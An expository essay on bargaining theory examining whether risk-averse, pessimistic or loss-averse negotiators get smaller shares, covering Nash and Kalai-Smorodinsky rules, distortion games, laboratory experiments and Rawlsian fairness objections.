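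Under expected utility, the breakdown game and the delay game lead to the same agreement if one uses the same utility function in both and a common discount factor. For other preferences, an analyst has to decide which game describes the negotiation. The breakdown game also becomes harder to solve, since a party's attitude to the next refusal may depend on how many came before. Volij and Winter avoid this problem by using power functions such as p².

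In *Bargaining and boldness*, Burgos, Grant and Kajii study the breakdown game with several parties and much more general attitudes to risk. As the chance of breakdown vanishes, the parties reach an agreement at which they are all equally bold at the margin. Marginal boldness is a party's willingness to risk disagreement for a small improvement, so the condition still makes sense when expected utility doesn't hold.

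They give a formula for people with rank-dependent preferences, which combine a curved utility function for money with weighted probabilities. Such a person values a chance p of a single prize at g(p)·u, where u is the utility of the prize. For a risk-averse party, the steepness of g at p = 1, written g′(1), measures how much it minds the first small departure from certainty. The outcome then maximises a weighted Nash product, and with two parties one can write it as

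u₁^(1/g₁′(1)) · u₂^(1/g₂′(1)).

For g(p) = p², g′(1) is 2, so the exponent is one half. A person with linear utility and these weights gets a third of the sum from a risk-neutral opponent. If he also has square-root utility, he gets only a fifth. In the breakdown game, then, each kind of caution reduces his share, and having both reduces it further.

The weights have the same form as bargaining power in weighted versions of Nash's rule. An economist who knew this person's utility for money but not his attitude to probabilities would blame his poor result on weak bargaining power, when it came from his fear of giving up a certainty.

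### Curvature and pessimism in opposite directions

Without a risk of breakdown, the two kinds of caution can have opposite effects. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion* (Driesen, Perea and Peters, 2009) summarises a 2003 paper by Köbberling and Peters on rank-dependent preferences, which found that under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule a bargainer does better against an opponent whose utility for money is more curved, but worse against one who is more pessimistic about probabilities.

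Two simple cases show how this can happen. When $100 is divisible, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives a person with square-root utility $38.20 against a risk-neutral opponent, because he values any middling share highly relative to the whole. Now suppose the prize is a single indivisible object, and the parties can share it only by lottery. One party weights probabilities by p² and the other is risk neutral. If p is the first party's chance of winning, the rule requires

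p² = 1 − p,

so the pessimist wins with a probability of 61.8%. He values a middling chance so little that he needs more of it to reach the same fraction of his best outcome. His utility for money wouldn't matter here, since he either gets the object or gets nothing.

The pattern doesn't hold for every rule or form of preference. In 1993, Safra and Itzhak Zilcha examined a wide family of preferences outside expected utility. According to Volij and Winter, Safra and Zilcha found that greater risk aversion has no consistent effect on the bargaining outcome, and gave an example in which one party's greater risk aversion hurts the other.

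### Loss aversion

People easily confuse loss aversion, another form of caution, with risk aversion. A loss-averse person gives extra weight to any shortfall below a reference level, such as the outcome he expected. His utility has a kink at that level, and its location depends on his expectations.

Jonathan Shalev proposed using the agreement itself as the reference level, so that each party expects what the rule gives it. The rule must then still select that agreement when losses count extra. Peters reports Shalev's finding that the Nash solution meets this condition if each party weights every dollar of loss by a constant multiple. Suppose two people with linear utility each expect $50, and losses count double for one of them. Giving up a dollar hurts him twice as much as it otherwise would, but so does getting nothing instead of $50. Conceding a dollar therefore takes away the same fraction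 of his gain from agreement as before, and the agreement remains $50 each.

Other agreements pass too. In this example, if the loss-averse person expects any amount from $33.33 to $50, Nash's rule gives him that amount. If he expects $33.33, failure would feel like a loss of $66.67 to him, so one more dollar adds only 1.5% to his gain over disagreement, the same percentage that a dollar adds to his opponent's. Whether loss aversion costs him anything therefore depends on what he expected when the talks began.

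The result also changes if he dreads large losses disproportionately. In an example from Peters, a person with a reference level of $50 values amounts above $25 in the ordinary way, but each dollar below $25 counts five times. This makes disagreement so bad for him that Nash's rule gives him $25 instead of $50. His share doesn't fall below $25 because the next dollar he gave up would count five times as much.

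Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, exactly one agreement is self-supporting. Driesen and colleagues show that the parties' loss aversion acts like unequal weights in the rule. If losses count double for one of two people with linear utility, he gets $41.42 of the $100 rather than $50, so even the simplest form of loss aversion costs him money.

### Which kinds of caution does the theorem cover?

The table compares three people who each bargain with the same risk-neutral opponent. Hugo follows expected utility theory with square-root utility and discounts that utility at the same rate as the opponent. Iris follows Yaari's theory with g(p) = p² and is as patient as the opponent. Jonas is risk neutral but has twice the opponent's discount rate. The last two columns show the limit as the chance of breakdown, or the time between offers, approaches zero.

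| | Value of a coin flip for $100 | Nash's rule, using attitudes to gambles | Breakdown game | Delay game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | $25 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Iris | $25 | $50 | $33.33 | $50 |
| Jonas | $50 | $50 | $50 | $33.33 |

The theorem about Nash's rule applies to Hugo's caution, which arises because extra money is worth less to him the more he has. Iris is cautious because she dislikes chance itself, which the theorem doesn't cover, and her caution puts her at a disadvantage only if the talks might collapse. Jonas isn't cautious at all, yet he gets as little as Hugo in the delay game.

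Applying the theorem to an actual negotiation therefore requires knowing why the parties want to settle and why they are reluctant to gamble. Hugo and Iris both value a coin flip for the whole $100 at $25, so that gamble doesn't reveal any difference between them. But in place of a flip between $50 and $100, Hugo would accept $72.86 and Iris $62.50.

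## What happens when risk attitudes are private or can be misstated?

The theorem about Nash's rule assumes that everyone knows both utility functions, but people can't directly observe each other's attitudes to risk. Suppose an arbitrator asks a man with square-root utility how he feels about gambles. He has a reason to lie if he knows that an honest answer will get him $33.33 of the $100 and that claiming to be risk neutral will get him $50.

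### The distortion game

Economists model such lies as a distortion game. Each party reports a utility function, the bargaining rule selects an agreement as if both reports were true, and each party judges the agreement by its true preferences. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, traces the technique to Kurz, who applied it to the theory of taxation that he and Aumann had developed. Most versions allow only concave reports, so a party may understate its risk aversion but can't claim to enjoy risk.

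The main result for a single divisible good is that, under Nash's rule, a party does best to report a linear utility function, whatever the other party reports. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) credits this result to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979).

This follows from the theorem because every concave utility function is a concave transformation of a linear one, so no report that the game allows can bring a party more money than reporting a linear one. The argument holds whatever the party's real utility function is, because everyone prefers more money to less. The party also does not need to know anything about its opponent.

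Both parties therefore claim to be risk neutral, and each gets $50. The cautious man gains $16.67 by lying. His risk-neutral opponent loses the same amount and can't recover it by misreporting, since his true preferences are already the least risk averse he is allowed to report. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also rewards reporting linear utility, because a linear utility function gives the lowest probability equivalents of any concave function.

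Bargainers who are penalized for revealing caution thus have a reason to hide it, and in this game hiding it removes the penalty. The theorem still describes how the rule responds to reported utility functions, but an equal split no longer shows that two bargainers are equally cautious. Gómez calls the equal split biased towards the more risk-averse party, the only one able to lie. That is fair only if the division under honest reports is the right standard of comparison.

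### Claims to enjoy risk

Kıbrıs suggests reading the restriction to concave reports as common knowledge that the parties are risk averse. Gómez accepts the restriction when an arbitrator sets the rules, but sees no reason why people who are willing to lie in an ordinary negotiation would stop at claiming to be risk neutral. He drops the restriction and assumes that the parties toss a coin for the whole sum if their reports produce a feasible set that isn't convex.

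His analysis relies on the fact that Nash's rule gives each party at least half of its highest reported utility. Joel Sobel first recognised the importance of this guarantee for distortion games. If both utilities are zero at disagreement and the solution is (v, w), the straight line through (v, w) with slope −w/v separates S from the pairs whose product exceeds vw. This line meets the axes at 2v and 2w. No point of S lies above it, so neither party's highest utility can be more than twice what it gets.

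Now suppose the risk-neutral opponent reports the utility function

1 − √(1 − z),

where z is his own fraction of the money. This is how someone who enjoys risk might feel, and it makes $75 worth only half as much as $100. The guarantee then gives him at least $75 whenever the rule applies. The cautious man could force a coin toss by claiming to be risk neutral, but to him the toss is worth only a sure $25. He can do no better than report his square-root utility truthfully, which also brings him $25.

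Other pairs of reports are also equilibria, and they can give the cautious man any amount from $25 to $50. These are the divisions that both parties like at least as much as the toss. Neither party has a report that is best against every report the other could make, and a party that can commit first can secure the end of the range it prefers. The man's actual caution matters again, because it makes the toss less attractive to him. It can even cost him more than it would if both parties were honest.

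In some equilibria both parties claim too much and toss the coin, although both would prefer a division that gave the cautious man $40. The range of outcomes depends on Gómez's assumption that excessive claims lead to a toss. If they led to disagreement instead, the same argument would support any division in which both get something.

### Several goods

When the parties divide more than one good and know each other's rankings of the possible bundles, they can misstate only their risk aversion. Kıbrıs and Gómez report that each party then does best by declaring the least concave utility function that fits its ranking, a result they also credit to Kannai. In the earlier example of the cask of wine and the sack of flour, Cara got 60% of the wine because her utility was the fourth root of Ann's. If she reports Ann's utility function instead, she gets the whole cask.

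If the rankings are private too, a party may also lie about which goods it likes, and no single report is best against every report the other party could make. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel 1981) studies this case for two parties who report concave, increasing utility functions and a way of breaking ties. Sobel's result covers a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai–Smorodinsky's. According to Kıbrıs, the rules in this class are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, and guarantee each party at least half of its highest reported utility.

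Sobel compared the distortion game with a market in which each party starts with half of every good. Each buys its favorite affordable bundle at fixed prices, and neither can plan to buy more of a good than exists. If the purchases equal the available supply of every good, the result is a constrained equal-income competitive allocation. Sobel proved that every such allocation, calculated from the true utilities, is an equilibrium outcome of the game.

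For example, if wine and flour have equal prices, Cara swaps her half of the flour for Ben's half of the wine. The same outcome arises in the distortion game if both report linear utility and claim that the cask and the sack are equally valuable. Ben's report then sets the prices Cara faces. The rule must leave him at least half of his reported total, so she can't get a bundle worth more than one whole good at those prices. She likes the full cask best of the bundles she can get, and the tie-breaking procedure can give it to her.

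Cara's caution has no effect on this outcome, because what she would buy at given prices depends only on how she ranks the bundles. The same is true of every outcome that Sobel's theorem covers, but the theorem doesn't single out one of them. If flour costs twice as much as wine, Cara can afford the whole cask and a quarter of the flour, which is also an equilibrium outcome.

The theorem also doesn't exclude other kinds of equilibria. But when both parties report linear utilities, every equilibrium produces one of these market allocations. Kıbrıs extends this result to any number of parties, provided that each prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle missing a good. He warns that lying can otherwise lead to inefficient outcomes.

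### Holding out against an unknown opponent

Players in a distortion game can misreport their risk attitudes without penalty, but a real negotiator who wants to look tough may have to hold out and lose money by doing so. *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* (Osborne, 1985) analyses a game in which the parties lose by waiting and neither knows how risk-averse the other is.

Suppose two people can produce $100 at a steady rate over a fixed period, but they can't start until they agree how to share it. Each demands 80% of the output. Either can concede at any moment, and then gets 20% of what they produce in the remaining time, while the other gets 80%. Some people are risk neutral and others have square-root utility, but all rank sure outcomes the same way, so the risk-averse ones are no less patient.

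As in the game where the parties lose only from delay, risk attitudes couldn't matter if each party knew exactly what the other would do. Osborne therefore chose a game in which the equilibrium involves randomisation. Neither party knows when the other will give in, so the model now includes the "strategic risk" that Roth described.

A risk-neutral person who waits through 1% of the remaining time gives up 1% of what he would get by conceding. If his opponent concedes first, he gets four times that amount. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent concedes during the wait is at least a third of 1%. For someone with square-root utility, quadrupling the money only doubles its utility, and losing 1% of the money lowers its utility by about half of 1%, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance is at least about half of 1%.

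In equilibrium, each side concedes at the rate that keeps the other willing to wait, so a side with a more cautious opponent must concede faster.

### How a cautious opponent can make one worse off

In Osborne's example, each member of one large group bargains with a random member of another. Half of the first group is risk neutral and the other half has square-root utility, while everyone in the second group is risk neutral.

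1. The first group concedes at the rate that keeps risk-neutral opponents waiting. Its cautious members give in first, and all of them have done so, unless their opponents conceded earlier, after seven-eighths of the period.
2. Until then, the second group concedes at the faster rate needed to keep those cautious members waiting.
3. After that, only risk-neutral members of the first group are still holding out, so the second group slows down. They average $26.37 each over the whole game.

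If everyone in the second group now has square-root utility, the first group must concede faster, so its cautious members have all conceded after three-quarters of the period. The second group slows down sooner, and the average for a risk-neutral member of the first group falls to $25.83. The cautious members are as well off as before, since they can do no better than concede at once.

The loss is only 54 cents, but it is the opposite of what the theorem about Nash's rule predicts, and it depends on how the parties meet. If all bargainers come from one group, greater caution among potential opponents helps the bolder members. In a group that is half risk neutral and half cautious, replacing the cautious members' square-root utility with fourth-root utility raises a risk-neutral person's average from $25.83 to $28.51. He gains because the change now makes the people he meets concede faster,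 whereas before it affected people on his own side.

These comparisons use one of the many equilibria of the game with two groups. In some others, one whole group gives in immediately. Osborne selects the equilibrium that remains when each person thinks there is a small chance that the opponent will concede at the start. Its outcome is wasteful even if everyone is identical. When all are risk neutral, for example, each person averages $20, so delay destroys $60 of the possible $100.

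### Why look more cautious than one is?

Osborne also lets people choose between two opening demands. Suppose cautious people demand 80% and risk-neutral people demand 90%, so that each demand reveals the person's type. A risk-neutral person then gains by demanding 80%, because a cautious opponent takes him to be cautious as well and concedes at the faster rate. By holding out to the end, he can average $26.67 against this opponent, compared with $20 if he demands 90%.

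The two types therefore can't consistently make different demands. Osborne finds a range of equilibria in which some people of each type make each demand, so he can't say how greater risk aversion would change the outcome when people choose their demands.

With fixed demands, a cautious person doesn't gain from belonging to a bolder group either. If a larger share of his group becomes less risk averse, opponents are less likely to think he is cautious, but in Osborne's equilibrium his payoff stays the same and the bolder members' payoff falls. People have an incentive to appear bold in the distortion game because its rule directly rewards appearing bold, and this incentive doesn't carry over to every negotiation.

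### When disagreement must never happen

Risk aversion was an advantage in the earlier example of an indivisible $100, where each person gets $20 if the talks fail. When risk attitudes were known, Nash's rule gave the person with square-root utility a 62% chance of winning the $100.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* shows that the less risk-averse party's advantage disappears if risk attitudes are private and the procedure must be efficient, meaning here that it never ends in disagreement. The parties report their attitudes, and the procedure assigns each a chance of winning. If it treats them symmetrically and gives them no reason to lie, each can expect an even chance, however risk-averse he is.

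The proof is short when the two people's attitudes are statistically independent. Since disagreement never happens, each person cares only about his chance of winning. If one claim brought a higher chance than another, everyone would make that claim. All honest claims must therefore bring the same chance, and by symmetry that chance is one half.

The paper proves that a claim about risk attitude can't affect the outcome even when the parties' attitudes are correlated, so that what one party says can make the other's claim more believable. The proof requires that every combination of attitudes be possible. The two parties' chances always add up to one, so they are choosing claims in a game of pure conflict. In such a game, each party can secure a certain average chance whatever the other does, and these two secure chances also add up to one. Nobody can expect less than his secure chance, and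 if some type expected more, the opponent would average less than he could secure.

People will accept the even lottery only if it is known that both prefer it to disagreement. Someone with square-root utility does, but someone with fourth-root utility would rather take the sure $20. The general result also requires exactly two parties and a feasible set whose outer edge is a straight line, as it is when the parties can only toss for one prize. With a bent edge, the result still holds if attitudes are independent or if one party has at most two possible types. It can fail when neither condition is met, and the paper gives a counterexample with three types on each side. Another counterexample has three parties whose attitudes are correlated.

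Even a small chance of disagreement makes risk attitudes matter again. Suppose a person can replace the 50-50 lottery with a 47% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disagreement and a 43% chance of losing. A person with square-root utility accepts because he values this as much as a 51.5% chance of winning, while a risk-neutral person refuses because he values it as much as only a 49% chance. Offering this choice therefore distinguishes the two people, which no efficient procedure can do.

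Two established solutions for bargaining with private information, one by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten and the other by Roger Myerson, allow some disagreement in this example, and their outcomes do depend on risk aversion. The paper argues for efficiency instead, because parties who see that the talks are about to fail would renegotiate. That objection does not apply if they can commit in advance not to renegotiate.

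## Do cautious people get less in bargaining experiments?

Experimenters can measure attitudes to risk that bargainers can't see in each other. In experiments that did this, cautious people usually got somewhat less when dividing money, as Nash's rule predicts. The effect is smaller than the rule implies, and other influences on the bargain often outweigh it.

Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that a person's willingness to tolerate risk is hard to observe in ordinary life, which makes theories that depend on it unusually difficult to test. Equal splits complicate laboratory tests, since two people dividing $20 may settle on $10 each because it seems fair or obvious, whatever their attitudes to risk.

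Small stakes are another problem. If utility depends on total wealth, someone with €1,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2 should get €9.95 out of €20 from a risk-neutral opponent. That is five cents less than an equal split, a difference too small for any experiment to detect. At these stakes, caution can noticeably affect the split only if people judge the €20 separately from their other wealth.

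### Taking risk attitudes out of the prediction

In 1979, Roth and Michael Malouf ran an experiment in which caution should have had no effect. Each pair divided lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of winning a prize and otherwise got nothing. If the pair failed to agree, both players got nothing.

With only two possible payoffs, a player's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 is the chance of winning. Nash's rule therefore gives each player half the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth and whether or not the players know each other's prizes. The method also removes the effect of pessimism like that of Iris, who weights probabilities by p². A 1% risk of breakdown reduces a 50% chance of the prize to 49.5%, so she would settle for 49.5% of the tickets, as anyone else would, provided she combines the two probabilities correctly.

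Agreements clustered tightly around half the tickets each, as predicted, when the prizes were equal or when each player knew only his own prize. When the prizes were unequal and both players knew them, agreements formed two clusters, one at equal chances of winning and the other at equal expected winnings.

Roth and Keith Murnighan explored the second cluster in 1982 with prizes of $20 and $5. Expected winnings are equal when the $20 player gets 20% of the tickets. Agreements clustered at both 20% and 50% when the $5 player knew both prizes, but only at 50% when he didn't, regardless of what the $20 player knew. Talks failed most often, in 33% of cases, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and he didn't know he was the only one. He then couldn't tell whether his opponent's disbelief about the smaller prize was honest or a ploy.

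Roth at first suspected that knowing the prizes simply gave players more strategies. But when another experiment described the prizes in units of an artificial commodity, the same kind of information did not have the same effect. He concluded that the second cluster is partly social and depends on a shared sense of which demands are credible.

Such focal divisions can strongly influence bargainers. Under Nash's rule, a person's share of a sum of money would fall from 50% to 20% only if his utility were the fourth root of the amount he received. So the lottery-ticket experiments count against any theory that uses only utilities, but they don't test whether caution is a disadvantage, because they were designed to exclude its effect.

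### Bringing caution back in

Attitudes to risk can affect the bargain only if there are at least three possible payoffs. Experimenters can add a third by letting players divide lottery tickets and making the disagreement payment different from the losing prize. The theory then predicts that risk aversion hurts a player if the losing prize is larger than the disagreement payment and helps him if it is smaller. Suppose the winner gets $10, the loser gets $1 and disagreement pays nothing. Against a risk-neutral opponent, Nash's rule gives someone with square-root utility 32% of the tickets. If the loser instead gets nothing and disagreement pays $2 each, he gets 62%, as in the earlier coin toss for $100.

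The reversal is a demanding test because cautious people might also be meek negotiators who dislike conflict, in which case they would do badly in both games. Only an explanation based on risk predicts that they do better in the second.

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested the game-theoretic predictions in three experiments, including the exception for agreements that might leave a party worse off than disagreement. Roth describes the general approach as measuring bargainers' attitudes to risk directly, instead of designing the game so that those attitudes can't matter. The results modestly confirmed the predictions, but at the sums involved, focal divisions had more effect than risk aversion.

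That comparison depends on the stakes. A focal division such as half each is the same for $10 and $10,000, but people may become more cautious as the sums grow. A weak effect may also reflect a general tendency to underuse bargaining advantages, rather than insensitivity to risk in particular. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, call it a recurring puzzle that bargainers exploit their position less than theory predicts. In their experiment, people earned their disagreement payments, and about a quarter of the time one person's payment exceeded half the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded too little to their bargaining positions. If people underuse an advantage that is stated in money, they will probably also underuse one that comes from an opponent's hidden caution.

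### When one party bears the risk

Embrey and colleagues tested White's theory that a residual claimant, who gets whatever is left after the other side receives a fixed payment, can get better terms when that remainder is risky. In their first experiment, 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs over the fixed payment, which came out of a total that averaged €20. Each pair had four minutes to exchange offers, could send no other messages and got nothing if they failed to agree. Each student played ten rounds with changing partners, two rounds for each of five distributions of the total. In every distribution, the possible totals were equally likely.

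Afterwards, the students stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of each of six lotteries. The experimenters used these answers to estimate each person's coefficient of relative risk aversion, ρ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for someone with square-root utility.

| Possible totals | Average agreed payment | Talks that failed | Claimant's average, counting failures |
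|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% | €9.43 |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% | €9.68 |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% | €8.87 |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% | €9.77 |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% | €9.10 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, using the average total of €20. Claimants received a premium for bearing risk, and it grew with the risk. But when only two totals were possible, they lost more money from failed talks than they gained from the premium, even without counting their dislike of risk. The failure rates come from only 48 negotiations per distribution, and only the highest differed significantly from the rate when the total was certain.

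Ideas of fairness may explain both the premium and the failures. When the total was certain, both sides said a neutral arbitrator would award the recipient of the fixed payment about €10. When the total could be either €12 or €28, the recipients said €9.58 on average and the claimants said €8.06. The average agreement was €8.80, between the two.

#### How much did caution cost?

Across the five distributions, more cautious recipients agreed to lower payments. A recipient with square-root utility agreed to an estimated €1 or so less than a risk-neutral one. For a certain €20, Nash's rule predicts a difference of €3.33, whether the claimant is risk neutral or has square-root utility. The estimate may be lower than the prediction partly because answers about six lotteries give a noisy estimate of ρ, and noise makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

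Caution cost claimants less when the total was riskier. With little risk, a claimant with square-root utility paid up to about €0.80 more than a risk-neutral one, but when the total was either €12 or €28, the difference was only about €0.08. Nash's rule also predicts that the difference shrinks as risk grows, from €3.33 to €0.45 if the recipient is risk-neutral.

Nearly all the agreements over a guaranteed €20 were equal splits, so attitudes to risk can't have affected them much. The estimated penalty for caution comes mostly from rounds in which the total was uncertain and no single division was obviously fair. The experiment therefore gives the theorem least support in its best-known case, where two people divide a guaranteed sum.

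The offers suggest that caution hurts recipients by making them bargain less hard. When Embrey and colleagues pooled all their sessions, they found that more cautious recipients opened with lower demands, made larger concessions and were more likely to be the one who accepted. A recipient who asked for €1 more at the start ended up with about 22 cents more if the talks succeeded. More cautious claimants, by contrast, opened with lower offers. They seem to have used their dislike of risk as a reason to seek compensation, which recipients can't do because their payment is fixed.

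#### Did exposure to risk help the claimant?

In White's theory, a small risk benefits mainly claimants who are more cautious than the other party. The experiment showed the opposite pattern. Claimants with ρ of at most 0.5 reached agreements worth €0.63 more in sure money when the total was risky than when it was a certain €20. For more cautious claimants, agreements over the risky total were worth €0.60 less, but this difference was not statistically significant.

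Some of this pattern would appear even if every claimant got identical terms, because the experimenters used each person's own ρ to convert a risky agreement into sure money, and the same gamble is worth less to someone with a higher ρ. Embrey and colleagues suggest that claimants did get nearly identical terms. Recipients couldn't see how cautious a claimant was, so they paid a premium suited to an average one, which overcompensated the bolder claimants. In the version published in 2021, Embrey and colleagues also attribute the result to recipients' weak bargaining strategies when the total was risky.

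A second experiment avoided the conversion into sure money by letting claimants choose between two distributions before they bargained. The 96 claimants picked the riskier one only a third of the time. The exception was a choice between a certain €20 and a distribution with three possible totals, where 52% took the risk. With three totals, a payment of €10 still leaves both parties with €10 if the total is €20, which may have made the risk easier to accept. It made no notable difference whether the recipient could be sure that the claimant had chosen the risk.

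Less cautious claimants again chose the riskier option more often. This is hard to interpret as evidence about bargaining power, because they would tend to choose that option even if it brought them no better terms.

With the riskiest total, the effect of caution also reversed in these rounds. More cautious claimants now paid less, with a claimant with square-root utility paying roughly €0.70 less than a risk-neutral one. Nash's rule doesn't predict this for a total of €12 or €28. But the claimants had usually chosen the risk themselves, so those who bargained over it were no longer representative. This makes the reversal weaker evidence against the rule than it would have been in the first experiment.

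### Caution or pessimism?

If the outcome of failed talks is uncertain, as in a lawsuit, a bargainer may accept a low settlement because he dislikes risk or because he expects to lose. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, gives an example in which disagreement yields 100 or 200 with equal chances. Someone with square-root utility would settle for about 146. If he overestimates his chance of the higher amount at 54%, he holds out for about 150, as a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would. Experiments that observe only the bargaining therefore can't separate risk preferences from beliefs. Dickinson raises this objection to a well-known 1992 study by Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues, whose results fit either risk aversion or pessimism.

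His own experiment measured both. First, each student in 63 pairs made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, which paid $7.70 or $0.20. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% to 100% over the ten choices, and a later switch to the riskier lottery indicated more caution. Each pair then bargained over a total of $2 in each of 15 two-minute rounds, and each player saw only his own payoffs.

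In five of the rounds, both players got nothing if they disagreed. In the other ten, if they disagreed, a computer drew a division at random that gave each player $1 on average. The draws had a standard deviation of 15 cents in five of these rounds and 60 cents in the other five. Before each of the ten, the players stated the average draw they expected, with a small reward for accuracy.

In Dickinson's experiment, 18% of the talks failed when disagreement paid nothing, compared with 58% and 61% when it led to a random draw. Pairs who were more optimistic about the draw failed to agree significantly more often, but risk aversion had no significant effect on the failure rate. Sellers gained from a higher price, and the more cautious ones accepted worse settlements and made final demands about 10 cents lower. More cautious buyers did not do worse in these ways. When Dickinson looked only at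 rounds that ended in disagreement, the effect on final demands either disappeared or showed up among buyers instead, depending on the statistical method.

Dickinson concludes that optimism matters more than risk aversion, but his design made optimism much larger than risk aversion in money terms. With the wider draws, the average seller expected to get about $1.18 from disagreement and the average buyer about $1.16, so together they expected 35 cents more than there was to divide. They were only mildly risk averse, with average coefficients of 0.12 for sellers and 0.23 for buyers, and the typical player was risk neutral. The usual approximation sets the risk premium at half the variance times the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which makes their risk aversion worth about 6 cents per pair. With the narrower draws, optimism was worth about 17 cents and risk aversion less than half a cent.

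The experiment therefore shows that mild caution can't offset common optimism when disagreement costs nothing on average. It's a weaker test of whether caution lowers a person's share when failed talks would destroy the whole sum, because only five of the 15 rounds had that rule.

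## Is the smaller share unfair?

Nash's solution can serve as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as a rule for an arbitrator. Only the rule can be unfair in itself, because correctly predicting an unjust agreement doesn't wrong anyone. An arbitrator who imposes the same division is choosing it, and owes the person who gets less a reason for that choice.

The economist Ken Binmore thinks people misunderstand Nash when they read his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti, who quotes Binmore in *Fair Bargains*, agrees about the axioms but thinks Nash's solution is fair for a different reason, which involves comparing people's gains.

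The two uses are linked when either party can walk out of the arbitration and haggle instead, because the bolder one won't accept much less than he expects to get by haggling. An arbitrator who can't compel them therefore has a practical reason to propose the predicted split. This would explain why an arbitrator might reward bargaining strength, but it doesn't show that doing so is fair.

### A poor person and a rich person divide $200

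The case for unfairness is clearest when a bargainer is cautious because of poverty. Suppose Kira has $100 and Leon has $1 million. They can share another $200 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise neither gets any. Both have the same utility function, the logarithm of total wealth, so they would make the same choices among gambles if they were equally rich. At Leon's wealth, this function is almost linear over a range of $200, so he is nearly risk neutral about this sum.

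If Kira gets x dollars, her utility gain is ln(1 + x/100), and Nash's rule maximises

ln(1 + x/100) · (200 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (200 − x)/(100 + x) = ln(1 + x/100), so x ≈ 85.46. Kira gets $85.46 and Leon, the millionaire, gets $114.54. At an even split, one more dollar would add 1% to Leon's gain but only 0.72% to Kira's, because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Kira would get $60.96 if she had only $10 of her own, and $97.69 if she had $1,000.

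Nash's rule can therefore widen an existing wealth gap. If two people with logarithmic utility have $300 each, they split the $200 equally. If one has $100 and the other $500, the poorer one gets $89.77, and the gap between them grows from $400 to about $420.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, use the same kind of utility function and find a similar tendency in a model of the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. In one version of the model, when two people who each have wealth of 5 divide 1,000, the proposer claims about 512. A proposer with wealth of 50 claims about 621. These are predictions, and Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan know of no experiment that has systematically tested how people from different backgrounds make such offers.

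### Rawls on threat advantage

The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known complaint about rules of this kind in his 1958 essay *Justice as Fairness*. He was criticizing a different bargaining solution, which R. B. Braithwaite had proposed in 1955 for two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to the noise. Because Matthew minds a breakdown less, Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17.

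Rawls then changes the instruments, making Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. The same analysis now lets Matthew play whenever he likes. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness". He rejects using game theory to infer what is fair, though he doesn't dispute it as mathematics or as an account of how rational egoists behave.

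The complaint also applies to Kira and Leon. Neither needs to make a threat, but Leon gets more because he would risk a larger chance of failure for another dollar. It also applies to every rule based only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, not just Nash's, because these rules start from a particular dispute and take the parties' preferences and positions as settled. Rawls holds that nobody can explain fairness that way. In his account, people first agree on general principles that will bind them in future disputes whose details they can't know. He compares this to designing a practice in which one's enemy will assign one's place. Someone who expected an enemy to put him in Kira's position would hardly choose a rule that pays the poorer party less.

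Rawls later wrote that political justice should not be based on threat advantage, wealth or native endowments (2001, quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He was writing about the principles that regulate a society's basic institutions, so a follower of Rawls could let Leon keep his $114.54 and object to the institutions that left Kira with $100 in the first place. Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities to benefit the worst off as much as possible. Fisher and McClennen examine one of his arguments for it and argue that only a bargaining model without threat advantage leads to the distribution the principle selects.

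One way to keep Nash's rule and still answer Rawls is to change what happens when talks fail. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, proposes that the parties choose their disagreement point on moral grounds and treat it as a set of rights, which would equalise their bargaining power. If Kira and Leon each had a right to $80 of the $200 whatever happened, Nash's rule would give Kira $99.49. But the guarantee settles $160 of the $200 before they start to bargain, so it accounts for nearly all of this near-equal split. Studtmann also derives his own rule for dividing the surplus, which satisfies five axioms of fairness but sometimes selects a point outside the feasible set. He therefore treats it as an ideal that workable rules such as Nash's can approach.

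### Is money the wrong measure?

Defenders of Nash's rule can reply that an agreement should be judged by how good it is for each person according to that person's own preferences, rather than by the dollars each receives. The table applies this standard to the division of $100 between a risk-neutral opponent and a cautious party with utility y^a, showing the cautious party's amount and both parties' probability equivalents.

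| Exponent a | Cautious party's amount | Cautious party's probability equivalent | Opponent's probability equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | $33.33 | 58% | 67% |
| 1/4 | $20 | 67% | 80% |

As the party becomes more cautious, it gets less money but comes closer, on its own utility scale, to getting the whole sum. The reply is most persuasive in extreme cases. Someone with a = 0.01 gets 99 cents, which he values as much as a 95% chance of the whole $100. An equal split would raise that figure only to 99%, while his opponent's would drop from 99% to 50%. It seems odd to insist on transferring $49 to someone when it makes so little difference to him.

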